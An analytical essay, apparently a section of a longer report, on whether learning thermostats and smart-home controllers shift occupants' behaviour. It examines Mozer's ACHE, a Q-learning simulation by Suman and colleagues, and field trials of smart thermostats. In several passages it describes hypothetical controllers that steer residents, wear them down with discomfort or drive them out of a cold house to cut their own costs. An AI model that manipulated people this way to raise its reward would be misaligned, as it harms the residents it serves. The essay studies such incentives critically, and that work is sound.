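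All of this can happen without ACHE making a mistake. In the example, level 12 saves 0.144 cents an hour and a complaint costs 1 cent, so the dimmer light is cheaper in the long run for anyone who complains less than about one time in seven. Even a controller that knew the resident's habits perfectly would choose level 12 for someone who objected one evening in ten. Mozer could have protected that person by setting a higher cost for an override, but ACHE would then have saved less energy.

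### What silence can mean

When the resident did not respond to a test of a lower level, ACHE treated this as evidence that the level was acceptable. He may not have noticed the difference between 12 and 15, in which case the saving left him no worse off.

But he may also have noticed the slightly dim light and put up with it, perhaps because he was reading and didn't want to get up. If his discomfort was smaller than the effort of adjusting the light, ACHE recorded it as zero. He may even have been asleep on the sofa, since ACHE's occupancy model kept counting a room with no motion as occupied until it detected movement in an adjacent zone that had been empty.

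Only some of these silences would involve a behaviour shift. A resident who never notices the difference behaves as he would have under brighter light. But a resident has changed his behaviour if he used to complain about level 12 and stopped because weeks of tests accustomed him to it or persuaded him that complaining is pointless. ACHE's estimate would fall in the same way in both cases.

If the tests did make the resident more tolerant, that would still be incidental influence rather than steering. ACHE's designers fixed the share of tests in advance, so ACHE did not learn to use them to wear him down. It would only exploit his added tolerance afterwards, once its estimates reflected it, as the short-sighted thermostat does after its resident has given up.

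We can't tell from the published results which of these happened. Mozer and colleagues plot the lighting controller's discomfort and energy costs over the three months, but the discomfort cost is a count of overrides, so a fall in it would be ambiguous. To interpret a fall, we would at least need to know how often Mozer corrected the same light level in the same room early and late in the trial.

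### The assumption that the resident stays the same

A discount factor of 0 is only safe if today's decision doesn't affect tomorrow's costs. On a backup slide about lighting, Mozer and colleagues state that "Decisions have no long term consequences" and that the next decision completely undoes the effect of the last. This is true of a lamp, since a bank of lights set to 12 this evening is no harder to set to 15 tomorrow.

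The chapter also assumes that the inhabitant's activities are "basically unaffected by ACHE's decisions". If the lights don't affect when he goes to the kitchen, for example, ACHE can treat his movements as something to predict and respond to. It can then make each lighting decision separately, with no reason to look beyond the current step.

The assumption makes learning much easier. With a positive discount factor, every estimate would depend on the estimates for the situations that follow, and those would depend on where the resident went next. ACHE would then have needed far more data, and the house produced about 90 events a night.

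ACHE's assumption that its decisions do not affect the resident's behaviour is plausible over short periods. Few people change their evening because a light is at level 12 instead of 15. The assumption is less plausible when the light is clearly wrong, or over several months. A resident who keeps finding the living room too dim to read in might start reading in the kitchen. ACHE would then record more visits to the kitchen and fewer corrections in the living room, but could not connect either change with its own decisions. Suman and colleagues later built their simulated smart home without this assumption.

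Even if the assumption was false, the discount factor of 0 kept ACHE from planning to change the resident, but it also kept ACHE from detecting any change it had caused in him.

### The heating controller looked ahead

The heating needed a different approach, because a furnace takes time to warm a house and a decision made now affects the temperature for hours. *The Neurothermostat*, by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, describes a controller that plans ahead instead of using Q-learning. Every ten minutes, it considers possible sequences of 12 on/off decisions for the furnace, covering the next two hours. It estimates the cost of each sequence from a model of the house and a prediction of when the resident will be at home, then carries out the first decision of the sequence with the lowest estimated cost.

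In its cost function, discomfort, here called "misery", rises with the gap between the actual and the preferred temperature, but is zero when nobody is home. A planner that expected people to go out when the house was cold could therefore save money by making it cold. The resident would leave, his misery would no longer count, and the furnace could stay off. A lighting controller with a discount factor of 0 would have little incentive to use a loophole like this, because it ignores future costs.

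The Neurothermostat could not find this plan because Mozer and colleagues assumed that indoor temperature does not affect whether anyone is at home. They made the assumption to save computation, since the controller then didn't have to predict occupancy again for every sequence it considered. But it also removed the path from the furnace through the resident's whereabouts to the cost from the planner's model. By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, a planner with such a model has no incentive to control whether he stays in.

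The evidence for the heating controller, the Neurothermostat, comes from simulations. They used eight months of real records, starting in September 1994, of when a single resident was in the house. With the lower of two prices for discomfort, the Neurothermostat cost $6.77 a day, compared with $7.49 for the best of three simpler policies, which raised the temperature whenever someone was in. But the controller could not affect the resident's comings and goings, which had already been recorded, or the preferred temperature, which was fixed at 22.5 °C. The lower cost is therefore no evidence of how a resident would have reacted to living with the controller.

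### "Mutual adaptation"

The slides end with a list of lessons from the house, the last of which is "Mutual adaptation". This suggests that the controller and its users adapted to each other, but the slide includes no example of a changed habit and no measurements.

This is in tension with the assumption that ACHE's decisions left his activities basically unaffected, although both can be true. The assumption concerned the lighting controller and only had to hold roughly from one event to the next. The lesson comes from living with the whole system and may refer to adjustments that took months, or to the heating. If it includes the lights, the assumption was a useful approximation that became less accurate over time.

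Another lesson on the list is that residents benefit from information, such as the consequences of turning up the thermostat. Giving them this information is an open attempt to influence what they do. A resident who learns what an extra degree costs may happily leave the thermostat alone to save money, even if he is colder than before. ACHE would count the lack of an override as comfort.

Mozer and colleagues also conclude that ACHE was "on balance a win", even as a prototype, and that living with it was critical for evaluating it. Mozer did live with it, but he was one person in one unusual house, and he had designed the system he was judging. He knew that ACHE ran tests and learned from corrections. He might therefore have corrected it more conscientiously than other people would, or been more patient with its mistakes because he wanted the project to work. Either would affect the overrides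 ACHE learned from, so his case alone cannot show how a family that had bought the system would have behaved.

The lighting study also lacked a comparison with ordinary automatic lights in the same house. *The Adaptive House*, another version of the slides by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, ends with the question of whether "a simple rule-based system" would "do 99% of the job". The question was about whether ACHE's complexity was worthwhile, but a few months with such a system would also have recorded how Mozer used his lights when nothing was learning from him. Without that record, there is no baseline for measuring a shift in his behaviour.

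## What did the smart-home simulation do, and where did task switching appear?

Mozer's house had no baseline, but a simulation can supply one by running the same occupant with and without a learning controller. Suman and colleagues made this comparison with four simulated occupants, A, B, C and D. With the controller running, A and B spent less time adjusting the temperature and humidity, while C and D spent more time on it and earned much less reward. The simulation also produced task switching, in which an occupant leaves an activity unfinished to start another.

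Like ACHE's lighting program, the controller uses Q-learning and loses a point whenever the occupant corrects it. But Mozer assumed that ACHE's decisions left his activities basically unaffected, whereas these simulated occupants can respond to an uncomfortable room by switching activities. The controller observes the current activity, temperature and humidity, so a change of activity also changes the state it responds to.

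The paper does not give the controller's learning rate or discount factor. *Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments* (Suman, Rivest and Etemad, 2021) gives a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.98 for a later system that also has to work out which occupant is at home. If the earlier controller used a similar discount factor, an override 20 steps later would still have carried about two-thirds of its weight, whereas in ACHE's lighting controller it carried none.

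### How warm the occupant feels

The simulation measures comfort by the predicted mean vote (PMV), a standard estimate of how warm or cold people feel, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed it around 1970, using ratings from a large number of people. The usual equation is

$$\text{PMV} = \left(0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028\right) L$$

Here $M$ is the heat the body produces, in watts per square metre of its surface. $L$ is the difference between that heat and the heat the body would lose in the room if its skin temperature and sweating stayed at comfortable levels. When the two are equal, $L$ and the PMV are both 0. By the standard's estimate, about 5 per cent of people would still be dissatisfied at a PMV of 0, and about 10 per cent at −0.5 or +0.5.

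Clothing, air movement and wall temperature all affect $L$, but the controller and the occupant can change only the air temperature and humidity. The simulation calculates how their adjustments change the conditions in the room, which in turn changes the PMV. In the standard equation, temperature has a much larger effect than humidity. For someone sitting at a desk in winter clothes, raising the relative humidity from 30 to 70 per cent has about the same effect as warming the room by one degree.

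The occupant's activity matters because a more active body produces more heat. Engineers express this as a metabolic rate, which is 1 for a person sitting quietly. In the later system, Suman and colleagues give one occupant rates of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 for its three activities. These differences are small (a workout would be 3 or more), but they change the temperature that feels right. The table applies the standard equation to a person in winter indoor clothes, at 50 per cent humidity, with almost still air and walls as warm as the air.

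| Metabolic rate | Neutral temperature | PMV between −0.5 and +0.5 | PMV between −0.25 and +0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23.3 °C | 21.4 to 25.1 °C | 22.4 to 24.2 °C |
| 1.2 | 21.6 °C | 19.2 to 23.8 °C | 20.4 to 22.7 °C |
| 1.4 | 19.8 °C | 17.1 to 22.5 °C | 18.5 to 21.2 °C |

With the wider comfort range, a thermostat could hold 22 °C all day and keep this person comfortable in every activity. No single temperature works for the narrower range, because the coolest acceptable setting for the first activity is more than a degree warmer than the warmest acceptable setting for the last. Someone with a narrow comfort range therefore has to adjust the temperature when changing activity, unless the controller does it first, and smaller errors by the controller are enough to make them uncomfortable.

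### How the occupant decides whether to stay

The simulated occupant also learns from reward. Suman and colleagues based it on a model of how people divide their time between tasks, from Gebhardt, Oulasvirta and Hilliges (2020), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving*. In this hierarchical model, the upper level chooses a task and the lower level decides whether to continue with it or leave. In the smart home, the tasks are rest, leisure and a workout. The occupant can also spend a step changing the temperature or humidity, but that step does not advance the task.

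Gebhardt and colleagues illustrate the model with a choice between writing a paper and browsing the web. Writing brings a high reward on completion, with a large penalty for leaving except at the end of a chapter. Browsing brings a small, steady reward, with little penalty for leaving. With a discount factor of 0, the simulated person immediately abandons the writing for the web. A far-sighted simulated person writes the whole paper without a break. In another run, the simulated person switches at the end of a chapter, as real people often do.

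So an occupant built this way may leave a task unfinished even in a perfectly comfortable home. Task switching is evidence of the controller's influence only if the same occupant switches more often, or differently, with the controller than without it.

The occupant estimates the value of each possible action as a sum of three parts:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) + Q_c(s,a) + Q_e(s,a)$$

$Q_r$ is the immediate reward. $Q_c$ is the reward the occupant expects from the rest of the current activity, until completing or leaving it. $Q_e$ is the reward expected after that. Cooking shows why the first two need to be separate. Chopping onions has a low or negative $Q_r$, but $Q_c$ is high because there will be something to eat at the end.

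$Q_e$ makes the occupant's decision to stay with an activity depend on the alternatives. Someone reading on the sofa may stop because the book has become dull or because something else has become more attractive, and the model could represent only the first reason without $Q_e$. $Q_e$ also means that a controller can affect other activities by making one uncomfortable.

### Two ways of counting discomfort

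In Gebhardt and colleagues' model, continuing earns the reward for the current point in the task, $r$, and leaving incurs a cost, $c$. Suman and colleagues add a discomfort term, $d$, based on the PMV, and use it in two different rules:

| Action | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $r - d$ | $r - d$ |
| Leave | $-c$ | $-c + d$ |

Under both rules, staying in an uncomfortable room reduces the occupant's reward. The second rule also rewards the occupant for leaving an activity when the room is uncomfortable. This extra reward might represent relief, but the occupant receives it on leaving, whether or not the next activity is more comfortable.

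On immediate reward alone, continuing beats leaving by $r + c - d$ under the first rule and by $r + c - 2d$ under the second. Discomfort counts twice under the second rule, so the occupant gives up an activity at half the discomfort. If continuing is worth 3 points and leaving carries a 2-point penalty, the occupant leaves when discomfort exceeds 5 points under the first rule and 2.5 under the second. The other two parts of the value, $Q_c$ and $Q_e$, can shift both thresholds.

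The simulated occupants differ in their reward rule, comfort range and metabolic rate. According to the abstract, a controller trained on a generic occupant could predict the preferences of others with similar rewards, but small variations in the reward structure could lead to unexpected task switching. A home thermostat that its manufacturer has trained on a typical customer is in roughly the same position.

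### What happened to each occupant

Suman and colleagues first trained each occupant for 350 episodes without the controller to complete its activities and set a comfortable temperature and humidity. They then trained it for another 150 episodes with the controller, which was also learning, so each could adapt to the other. They repeated the procedure 50 times. The table shows the occupants' rewards, not the controller's.

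| Occupant | Steps spent adjusting, without controller | Steps spent adjusting, with controller | Mean reward, without controller | Mean reward, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

One sentence in the paper describes D as having more reward and fewer steps, but the paper's table shows the opposite. The figures given here are from the table.

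The controller nearly halved occupant A's adjusting and reduced occupant B's by more than a third. Both behaviour shifts were harmless. Reward rose by only 3 per cent for A and less than half a per cent for B, because these occupants were already good at looking after themselves and the controller had little left to improve.

The losses were much larger, with C's reward falling by a quarter and D's by a fifth. Without the controller, C had earned more than any of the others, even though it made the most adjustments. It seems to have managed its own climate well but needed to give it a lot of attention, and the controller then left it with more to do.

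Extra time spent on the controls can hardly explain all of the lost points. A saved 10 steps and gained 7 points, whereas C spent 10 more steps and lost 67. D spent only 4 more steps and lost 54. The occupants' reward rules may differ, so a point may not be worth the same to each of them, but the gap is wide. Most of the loss probably came from other sources, such as penalties for sitting in an uncomfortable room or for leaving, or missed rewards for finishing an activity.

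D's adjustments rose by less than a fifth, so D's loss would hardly have affected the controller's score. A manufacturer might have attributed such a rise to a fussy customer or a cold month.

François Rivest says the simulated person spent more time changing the temperature and activities with the system than without it, which he calls "the opposite of the smart home objective" (*How Smart Homes Alter Human Behavior*, BINUS University, 2022, a repost of a magazine article about the study). According to the article, this happened when the controller was slightly wrong about the occupant's preferences.

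### Why C left its activities early

The researchers examined the three parts of C's value. With the controller present, $Q_c$ fell and $Q_e$ rose. C had learned to expect less from the rest of its current activity and more from what came afterwards, so it had more reason to leave that activity.

This example uses invented numbers for an occupant halfway through a leisure activity. Continuing is worth 3 points and leaving has a 2-point penalty. At first the room is comfortable. Later, with the controller present, it is too cold, which adds a 4-point discomfort penalty.

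| Situation and action | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | $Q_e$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable room, continue | 3 | 25 | 40 | 68 |
| Comfortable room, leave | −2 | 0 | 45 | 43 |
| Cold room, continue | −1 | 8 | 44 | 51 |
| Cold room, leave under the first rule | −2 | 0 | 50 | 48 |
| Cold room, leave under the second rule | 2 | 0 | 50 | 52 |

In the comfortable room, the occupant stays because it would lose the 25 points still to come from the activity if it left. In the cold room, it expects only 8 of those points, because it has learned that the coming steps will be uncomfortable and that it will have to spend some of them correcting the temperature. Under the first rule, staying is still better by 3 points, so it stays. The second rule differs only in giving the occupant 4 points for leaving an uncomfortable room. This makes leaving better by 1 point, so the occupant abandons its leisure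 activity.

The example also shows how $Q_e$ can rise while the occupant's total reward falls, as happened with C. In the cold room, the occupant's best option is to leave. Leaving is worth 52 points, which is more than staying there but less than the 68 points its best option is worth in the comfortable room.

Leaving activities early may itself cause part of the rise in $Q_e$. In Gebhardt and colleagues' model, an activity can take a varying number of steps, and the value of whatever follows is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps until then. Suppose the outside activities are worth 50 points and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If the occupant expects to stay for ten more steps, the outside activities are worth about 30 points now. If it expects to leave after two, they are worth about 45. So once an occupant starts leaving activities early, its estimate of $Q_e$ rises even if nothing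 outside has improved.

The controller could also increase task switching. Because the activity is part of its state, it uses a different set of estimates as soon as C moves from leisure to rest. The setting it has learned for rest may also be wrong for C, who then has to correct the room again or move on. Frequent switching also means that the controller learns from many short, interrupted stays in each activity instead of a few long ones. The changes in $Q_c$ and $Q_e$ are consistent with this account but do not establish it, because they describe only the occupant's side of the interaction.

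### Two occupants in one home

Most homes have more than one occupant, and a room can have only one temperature at a time, so Suman and colleagues also simulated pairs of occupants sharing the home. They paired A with B, A with C, A with D, and C with an occupant almost identical to it. According to the abstract of the journal version, reproduced in the University of Málaga's *Unexpected consequences of training smarthome systems with reinforcement learning*, some pairs behaved normally, while others showed the same unexpected behaviour as the single occupants.

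A with C is the most informative pair. C had problems with the controller when it was alone, but when it shared a home with A, no anomaly appeared until the comfort range was narrowed. C's behaviour was therefore not a fixed property of C, or of C and the controller together, since sharing a home with A and having a wide enough comfort range were sufficient to prevent it.

The temperatures calculated earlier suggest why the range matters so much. When the range is wide, two people doing different things can usually share a setting, and neither will mind if the controller is off by half a degree. When it is narrow, a setting that suits the person resting is too warm for the one exercising. The controller then loses points whatever it does, and each correction by one occupant may make the other uncomfortable.

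Pairing C with its near-copy removes large differences in temperature preference as a possible explanation for trouble in a shared home. The two occupants largely agree on the right temperature for a given activity, so any conflict arises mostly because they are doing different things at the same time.

Occupants can avoid some of these conflicts by changing the order of their activities. Suppose two people with the metabolic rates given earlier each plan to rest, have some leisure time and exercise. One does them in that order and the other in reverse. At first, the person resting needs about 23 °C and the person exercising needs about 20 °C. At the end of the day, their needs are swapped. If the second person adopts the first person's order, both need the same temperature at any given time, and it has to change only twice.

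The simulated pairs similarly reordered their activities to match their thermal needs, and Suman and colleagues found that they did so with or without the controller. The reordering is therefore not evidence that the controller shifted their behaviour. BINUS University presents it among the effects of smart homes on people and says the occupants did it to spend less time changing the temperature, but two people who share an ordinary dial have the same reason to coordinate. In a real home, an observer who began watching on the day the thermostat arrived could easily credit the thermostat with the reordering.

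Suman and colleagues found that in a shared home, the controller became biased towards the occupant who gave it more feedback. This follows from its reward, which falls by the same amount whoever makes the correction. Suppose one resident likes 22 °C and overrides the controller four times an evening when the room is at 20 °C, while the other likes 20 °C but objects only once an evening at 22 °C. The controller loses fewer points at 22 °C, so it would choose that setting even if the quieter resident were much more uncomfortable.

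An occupant that learns could in principle take advantage of this. Each override uses up a step but moves the controller's estimates towards the temperature the occupant prefers, so a far-sighted occupant may gain by overriding more often than its immediate discomfort would justify. Its housemate could do the same, or could give up and put on a jumper.

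## Did the simulated controller steer its users or only fit them badly?

Suman and colleagues wanted to know whether a smart home could "exploit" its occupants to raise its own reward. Occupant C began leaving activities early and lost a quarter of its reward, but it was more likely reacting to a controller that fitted it badly than being exploited. The controller lost reward too, because it loses a point for each adjustment C makes, and C's adjustments rose from 26 steps to 36.

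### What the controller gained from C

The rise in adjustments does not show whether the controller steered C or only fitted it badly. A badly fitting controller might have provoked 50 adjustments from an occupant that kept to its usual activities. If leaving early reduced that number to 36, the controller lost 14 fewer points because of C's new behaviour, and it could have learned to encourage that behaviour.

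However, the controller could also have done nothing. If it had left every setting unchanged, C would have been in much the same position as in a home without a controller, and the controller would have lost about 26 points. With D, it would have lost about 22 points by doing nothing, but it actually lost 26. A controller that had found a way to benefit from exploiting either occupant should at least have done better than if it had done nothing.

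The controller might still have been finding a way to steer its users. In the invented example of the resident who gives up, overrides rise before they fall, and an average that included the early episodes could hide the fall. A plot of C's adjustments over the 150 episodes with the controller would help distinguish steering from a poor fit. If the adjustments climbed at first and then dropped well below 26, that would suggest steering, whereas if they stayed near 36, that would suggest a poor fit.

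A clear case of steering would require C to make fewer adjustments while C's own reward also fell. The controller might, for instance, keep the room too cold for leisure until C switched to a workout, during which C never touched the controls. The pattern would also have to disappear in a controller that lost no reward when C made an adjustment. Otherwise the cold room could be a mistake that happened to increase the controller's reward.

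A and B come closer to the definition of steering than C does, because the controller learned from their adjustments and scored better once they made fewer. But they were slightly better off too, so the controller was working as intended. The changes in C and D look like incidental influence, since the controller caused them and did worse than if it had left the room alone.

### Why leaving can pay

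The occupant's own reward is enough to explain why it might leave. Suppose continuing an activity is worth 1 point, leaving carries no penalty and the discomfort is 0.8. On immediate reward alone, leaving is 0.2 points worse than continuing under the first rule. Under the second rule, which counts discomfort twice, leaving is 0.6 points better. The controller's reward is not part of either calculation, so discomfort from a broken boiler would have the same effect as discomfort the controller produced to raise its own reward.

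These sums leave out future value, but comparing routines that the occupant could repeat indefinitely accounts for some of it. The comparison uses the same numbers, with the assumptions that every activity is equally uncomfortable and that leaving and making an adjustment each take one step. During an adjustment, the occupant is uncomfortable and earns nothing from its activity. The room is then comfortable until the controller undoes the adjustment.

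| Routine | Average reward per step, first rule | Average reward per step, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and put up with the discomfort | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Continue for one step, leave on the next | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Adjust, then two comfortable steps | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adjust, then three comfortable steps | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Even if correcting the room lasts only two steps, it is still the best routine under the first rule, but under the second the occupant earns more by hopping from one activity to the next. Each departure restores the points lost to discomfort in the step before, so hopping earns half a point per step however uncomfortable the room is. This would be like a person walking back and forth between two equally cold rooms and feeling relieved every time.

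Rewards for finishing an activity would make switching tasks less attractive, so the table doesn't show what C did. It does show that the second rule can produce task switching because of how it counts relief. In their June 2021 preprint, Suman and colleagues themselves linked unexpected switching to small variations in the reward structure. The abstract of their journal version, in the August 2022 issue, still reports frequent changes of activity and more time spent on the controls, but it does not name the reward structure as a cause.

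### Gaps in the design

C differs from A in its reward rule, comfort range and metabolic rates, so comparing the two cannot show which difference caused the trouble. Changing them one at a time would have taken only a few more runs. For example, if A had started switching between activities when given only C's reward rule, the rule would be enough to explain the switching.

C's metabolic rates are also strange, because the highest is for rest, when real people produce the least heat. A controller trained on an ordinary occupant would learn to warm the room for rest, which is when C needs it coolest. If the ordinary rates were 1 at rest and 1.4 during a workout, and C's were reversed, the temperatures that suit the ordinary occupant would give C a PMV of roughly +0.6 at rest and −0.9 during the workout. Those values are too warm and too cold, respectively, even for someone with the wider comfort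 range.

A controller that kept updating its estimates should have been able to correct this, because it observes the activity. The preprint describes the home and the occupant as adapting to one another and says the home "fails to learn" C's preferences. This wording suggests that the controller was still learning with C and D, but the preprint never says so explicitly.

If the controller kept learning after C arrived, its poor fit to C needs explaining. At the learning rate of 0.05 that Suman and colleagues used in their later system, an old estimate loses half its weight after 14 updates, so 150 episodes should have been plenty for any situation that came up often. Perhaps C's behaviour kept changing and the estimates lagged behind, or perhaps the controller had nearly stopped trying settings at random by the time C arrived. If the controller had stopped learning altogether, C's reactions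 could not have shaped its policy, and it could have steered C only in ways that had worked on the occupant it trained with. In both cases, poor fit is a simpler explanation than steering.

The simulation also has no fixed controller for comparison. A program that always warmed the room for rest and cooled it for workouts might have suited C just as badly. If C had also adjusted the room 36 times with that program, we would have no reason to attribute the extra adjustments to reinforcement learning.

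The evidence for switching is weaker than the evidence for lost reward. The preprint shows switching only in plots of sample runs. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times and could have reported how often C left an activity early with and without the controller, but they gave no count. An occupant like C may leave activities early in any home, so a few plots cannot show how much the controller increased this behaviour.

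The paper's text and table also contradict each other about D. If the text is right, D did well with the controller, and the only evidence that a single occupant can be harmed is C, whose metabolic rates are odd. The journal version may have corrected this or filled some of the other gaps.

Still, the simulation supports the narrower claim that an occupant unlike the one a controller trained with can end up worse off than with no controller. Removing the controller's incentive to influence people would not help such an occupant. A short-sighted controller, or one penalised only for the overrides a fixed model predicts, can hold the wrong temperature just as easily as a far-sighted one.

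### How well the model predicts people

How much we can learn about people from C's behaviour depends on the model that determines when C leaves an activity. Gebhardt and colleagues tested the original version of this model on real people, without the smart home or any discomfort. They recruited 218 participants, nearly all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and excluded seven who never switched between tasks.

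Each participant had six tasks open in browser tabs. The tasks were of four types: reading an avalanche bulletin and answering questions on it, typing out phrases, solving sums, and picking out pictures of airplanes. The researchers told participants how each task earned points and asked them to collect as many as possible before time ran out, without saying when that would be. Participants received $5 for completing the study and up to $3 more depending on their points. They did between two and five rounds, and the session took 39 minutes on average.

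For each person, the researchers adjusted the model's discount factor and switching costs to match the switches in every round but the last, then used the model to predict the last round. For comparison, they also predicted that round with a short-sighted model that accounted for only the next step, and with one that chose at random.

| Prediction | Hierarchical model | Short-sighted model | Random choice |
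|---|---|---|---|
| That the person leaves a task | 85% correct | 75% | 50% |
| That the person continues a task | 86% correct | 73% | 50% |
| Which task comes next | 51% correct | 41% | 22% |

The hierarchical model performed best on all three measures and more closely predicted the points in a task at which people tended to switch. It was no better than the short-sighted model at predicting the overall order of tasks. This is decent evidence that people look beyond the next step when they decide whether to carry on, and a reason not to rely on the immediate-reward sums alone.

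The 85 per cent needs careful interpretation, though, because people stayed at 95 per cent of their decisions. Out of 100 decisions, a typical participant would leave about five times, and the model would correctly predict four of those departures. It would also predict departures at about 13 of the 95 points where the person stayed, so roughly three-quarters of its predicted departures would be false alarms. These figures are approximate because they combine averages across participants. This kind of error is worrying because Suman and colleagues used the model to find out whether occupants leave too early.

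The model's parameters are also hard to estimate from people's behaviour. When Gebhardt and colleagues fitted the same person's data twice, the two estimates of the discount factor differed by 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four numbers that scale the cost of switching for each type of task differed by between 0.32 and 0.38 on the same scale. Two numbers picked at random from that scale differ by 0.33 on average, so the fits provided almost no information about these costs. The researchers attribute the unreliability to the difficulty of telling whether a person who sticks with a task is far-sighted or just finds switching costly.

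This is a problem for the smart home because the size of the leaving penalty partly determines whether C stays. Suman and colleagues chose the rewards and penalties for rest, leisure and a workout without fitting them to anyone. They also added the discomfort terms, including the one that rewards leaving an uncomfortable room. Gebhardt and colleagues' test covers neither change.

People also learned much faster than the model did. Participants averaged about 25 points in their first round and 37 in their third, while the researchers trained the model for 250 episodes. A resident might therefore work around a badly fitting thermostat within days, long before the thermostat had learned anything from the new behaviour. C and its controller, by contrast, had 150 episodes in which each could disrupt the other's learning.

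### Does discomfort make people switch tasks?

Suman and colleagues cite 2011 research by Li Lan and colleagues for the idea that people change activities when they are too hot or too cold. That research relates discomfort from heat to how well people do office work. Lan, Wargocki and Lian (2012) explain that this matters to employers because office workers' salaries in developed countries cost many times more than running the building, so even a small improvement in performance can be worth a lot of money.

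An employee who gets through less work in a hot office may be working more slowly, making more mistakes or taking breaks, and a measure of output doesn't distinguish between these. Lower output therefore doesn't show that people switch activities when they are uncomfortable. The link between temperature and performance is a good reason to subtract something for discomfort while the occupant continues an activity, but it gives much less support to the second rule, under which leaving an uncomfortable activity earns a reward of the same size.

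Other experiments on temperature have the same limitation. Schiavon, Yang and colleagues, in *Thermal comfort perceived air quality and cognitive performance*, put 56 people used to a tropical climate through 90-minute sessions at 23, 26 and 29 °C, with humidity held at 60 per cent. At the two higher temperatures, they ran one session with a fan that participants could control and one without. They measured comfort, perceived air quality, symptoms and cognitive performance, but not whether participants would have preferred a different activity.

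People can often get comfortable without touching the thermostat or abandoning what they are doing, for example by using a fan or changing their clothing. In a laboratory experiment with 30 women doing simulated office work for nearly five hours at a time, reminders to adjust their clothes were enough to keep them comfortable at 20, 23 and 26 °C. Occupant C had no jumper, fan or blanket, so it could only adjust the thermostat, put up with the discomfort or leave the activity. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how often discomfort would lead to either of the behaviours the researchers counted as unexpected.

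Switching is still plausible, since most people have cut an evening short because a room was too cold. But the simulation depends on how much colder a room has to be before someone stops reading and whether they start again once it warms up, and the experiments do not measure either.

### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the switching result, with new simulated occupants or with real people. In their follow-up, Suman and colleagues tried instead to improve the fit.

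*Impact of Reinforcement Learning Enabled Smart Homes on Humans*, Suman's thesis covering both projects, says that the first controller "lacks personalization for the occupant". The second therefore continually estimates which occupant is at home, based on the temperature and humidity they prefer for each activity, and adapts its settings to match. It identified the right occupant 98 per cent of the time with two possible occupants, 91 per cent with three, 76 per cent with four and 67 per cent with five. Personalisation is a sensible remedy if C's trouble came from a poor fit. But with five possible occupants, the controller would mistake one for another about a third of the time, and someone with C's narrow tolerance could get a housemate's settings.

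*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) studies a related problem using data from 14 real people. It trains a model to predict each person's thermal preference from physiological and environmental measurements, then uses this "comfort oracle" to test three families of reinforcement-learning controllers. The family of controller had a statistically significant effect on how well the system regulated temperature, but the choice of measurements did not significantly affect how well the model predicted preferences. Suman and colleagues tried only Q-learning in their first study, so another method might have fitted C better.

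Such an oracle is better grounded than four invented occupants, but it replaces the person with a predictor of thermal preference. The predictor doesn't model someone putting down a book or cutting a workout short, so this kind of test could not reproduce C's switching even if real people behaved that way.

When the smart-home study came out, Ali Etemad, one of its three authors, said that it would be "very interesting to collect some real data" and compare it with the simulations, according to BINUS University. Five years later, nobody seems to have made that comparison.

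## How do people change when they live with an automated thermostat?

People who live with an automated thermostat change how they use their heating. Field studies describe owners who override the schedule almost twice a day, who hold back corrections so that the device won't learn the wrong thing, and who after a year no longer know what it is doing. There is much less evidence that they change their other activities or come to prefer a different temperature. The thermostats in these studies followed schedules or predicted preferences, and the published descriptions don't suggest that any of them learned from rewards. The studies therefore show how people react to automation, but not how a reward-optimising controller would respond to those reactions.

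### Thermostats assigned at random

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised trials in California with 1,385 households that had volunteered at shopping centres, markets and festivals. Half were offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat, and the other half kept the thermostat they had. Installers fitted the new device in 73 per cent of the homes offered one, and most of the others in that group turned it down.

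This thermostat followed a schedule the user entered. It learned how heating and cooling affected the indoor temperature so that it could time changes between setpoints, but it did not learn the user's preferences. Its app was also meant to influence users openly. It compared their settings with those of similar households and, when someone made a temporary change that saved energy, offered to make the change permanent.

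Over 18 months, the researchers collected more than 16 million hourly readings of electricity use and almost 700,000 daily readings of gas use. Engineering estimates had predicted savings of 1.3 per cent on electricity and 4 per cent on gas. In the most detailed model, the thermostat cut electricity use by 0.09 per cent and raised gas use by 1.7 per cent, but neither effect was statistically significant. The gas result is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving. The margin of error for electricity is nearly 4 per cent either way, so a saving of 1.3 per cent could have gone undetected.

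Brandon and colleagues looked for the cause of the missing savings in a log of almost four million events from 372 of the homes with the new thermostat, covering July 2012 to January 2013. Almost every household programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. The schedules were economical, with average setpoints of about 18 °C for heating and 26 °C for cooling. But people overrode them an average of 1.7 times a day, generally to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. The researchers conclude that by overriding their schedules, users undid the savings built into them.

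They then compared the gas use of different groups of users in the Northern California trial with that of the control group, which used 1.42 therms a day.

| Households assigned the thermostat | Gas use compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Above the median for scheduled setpoints | 8% lower |
| Top tenth for scheduled setpoints | 19% lower |
| Below the median for overrides | 3% lower (not significant) |
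| Top tenth for overrides | 32% higher |
| Unclassified, including homes that never got the device | 12% higher |

The heaviest overriders used far more gas, which fits the researchers' explanation. But people chose how often to override, and a household that likes a warm house would probably use more gas with any thermostat. The group in the last row used 12 per cent more gas than the control group even though some of its homes never had the new thermostat, which suggests that such differences between households matter. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons as cause and effect.

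Some overrides were also part of an economical routine. A few households set the heating to about 13 °C in the morning, which effectively switched it off, and overrode that setting when they got home. This is a sensible way to use the device for someone who leaves at a fixed time but returns at varying times. A controller that lost a point for each override would be penalised for this routine every day, as if the users were dissatisfied.

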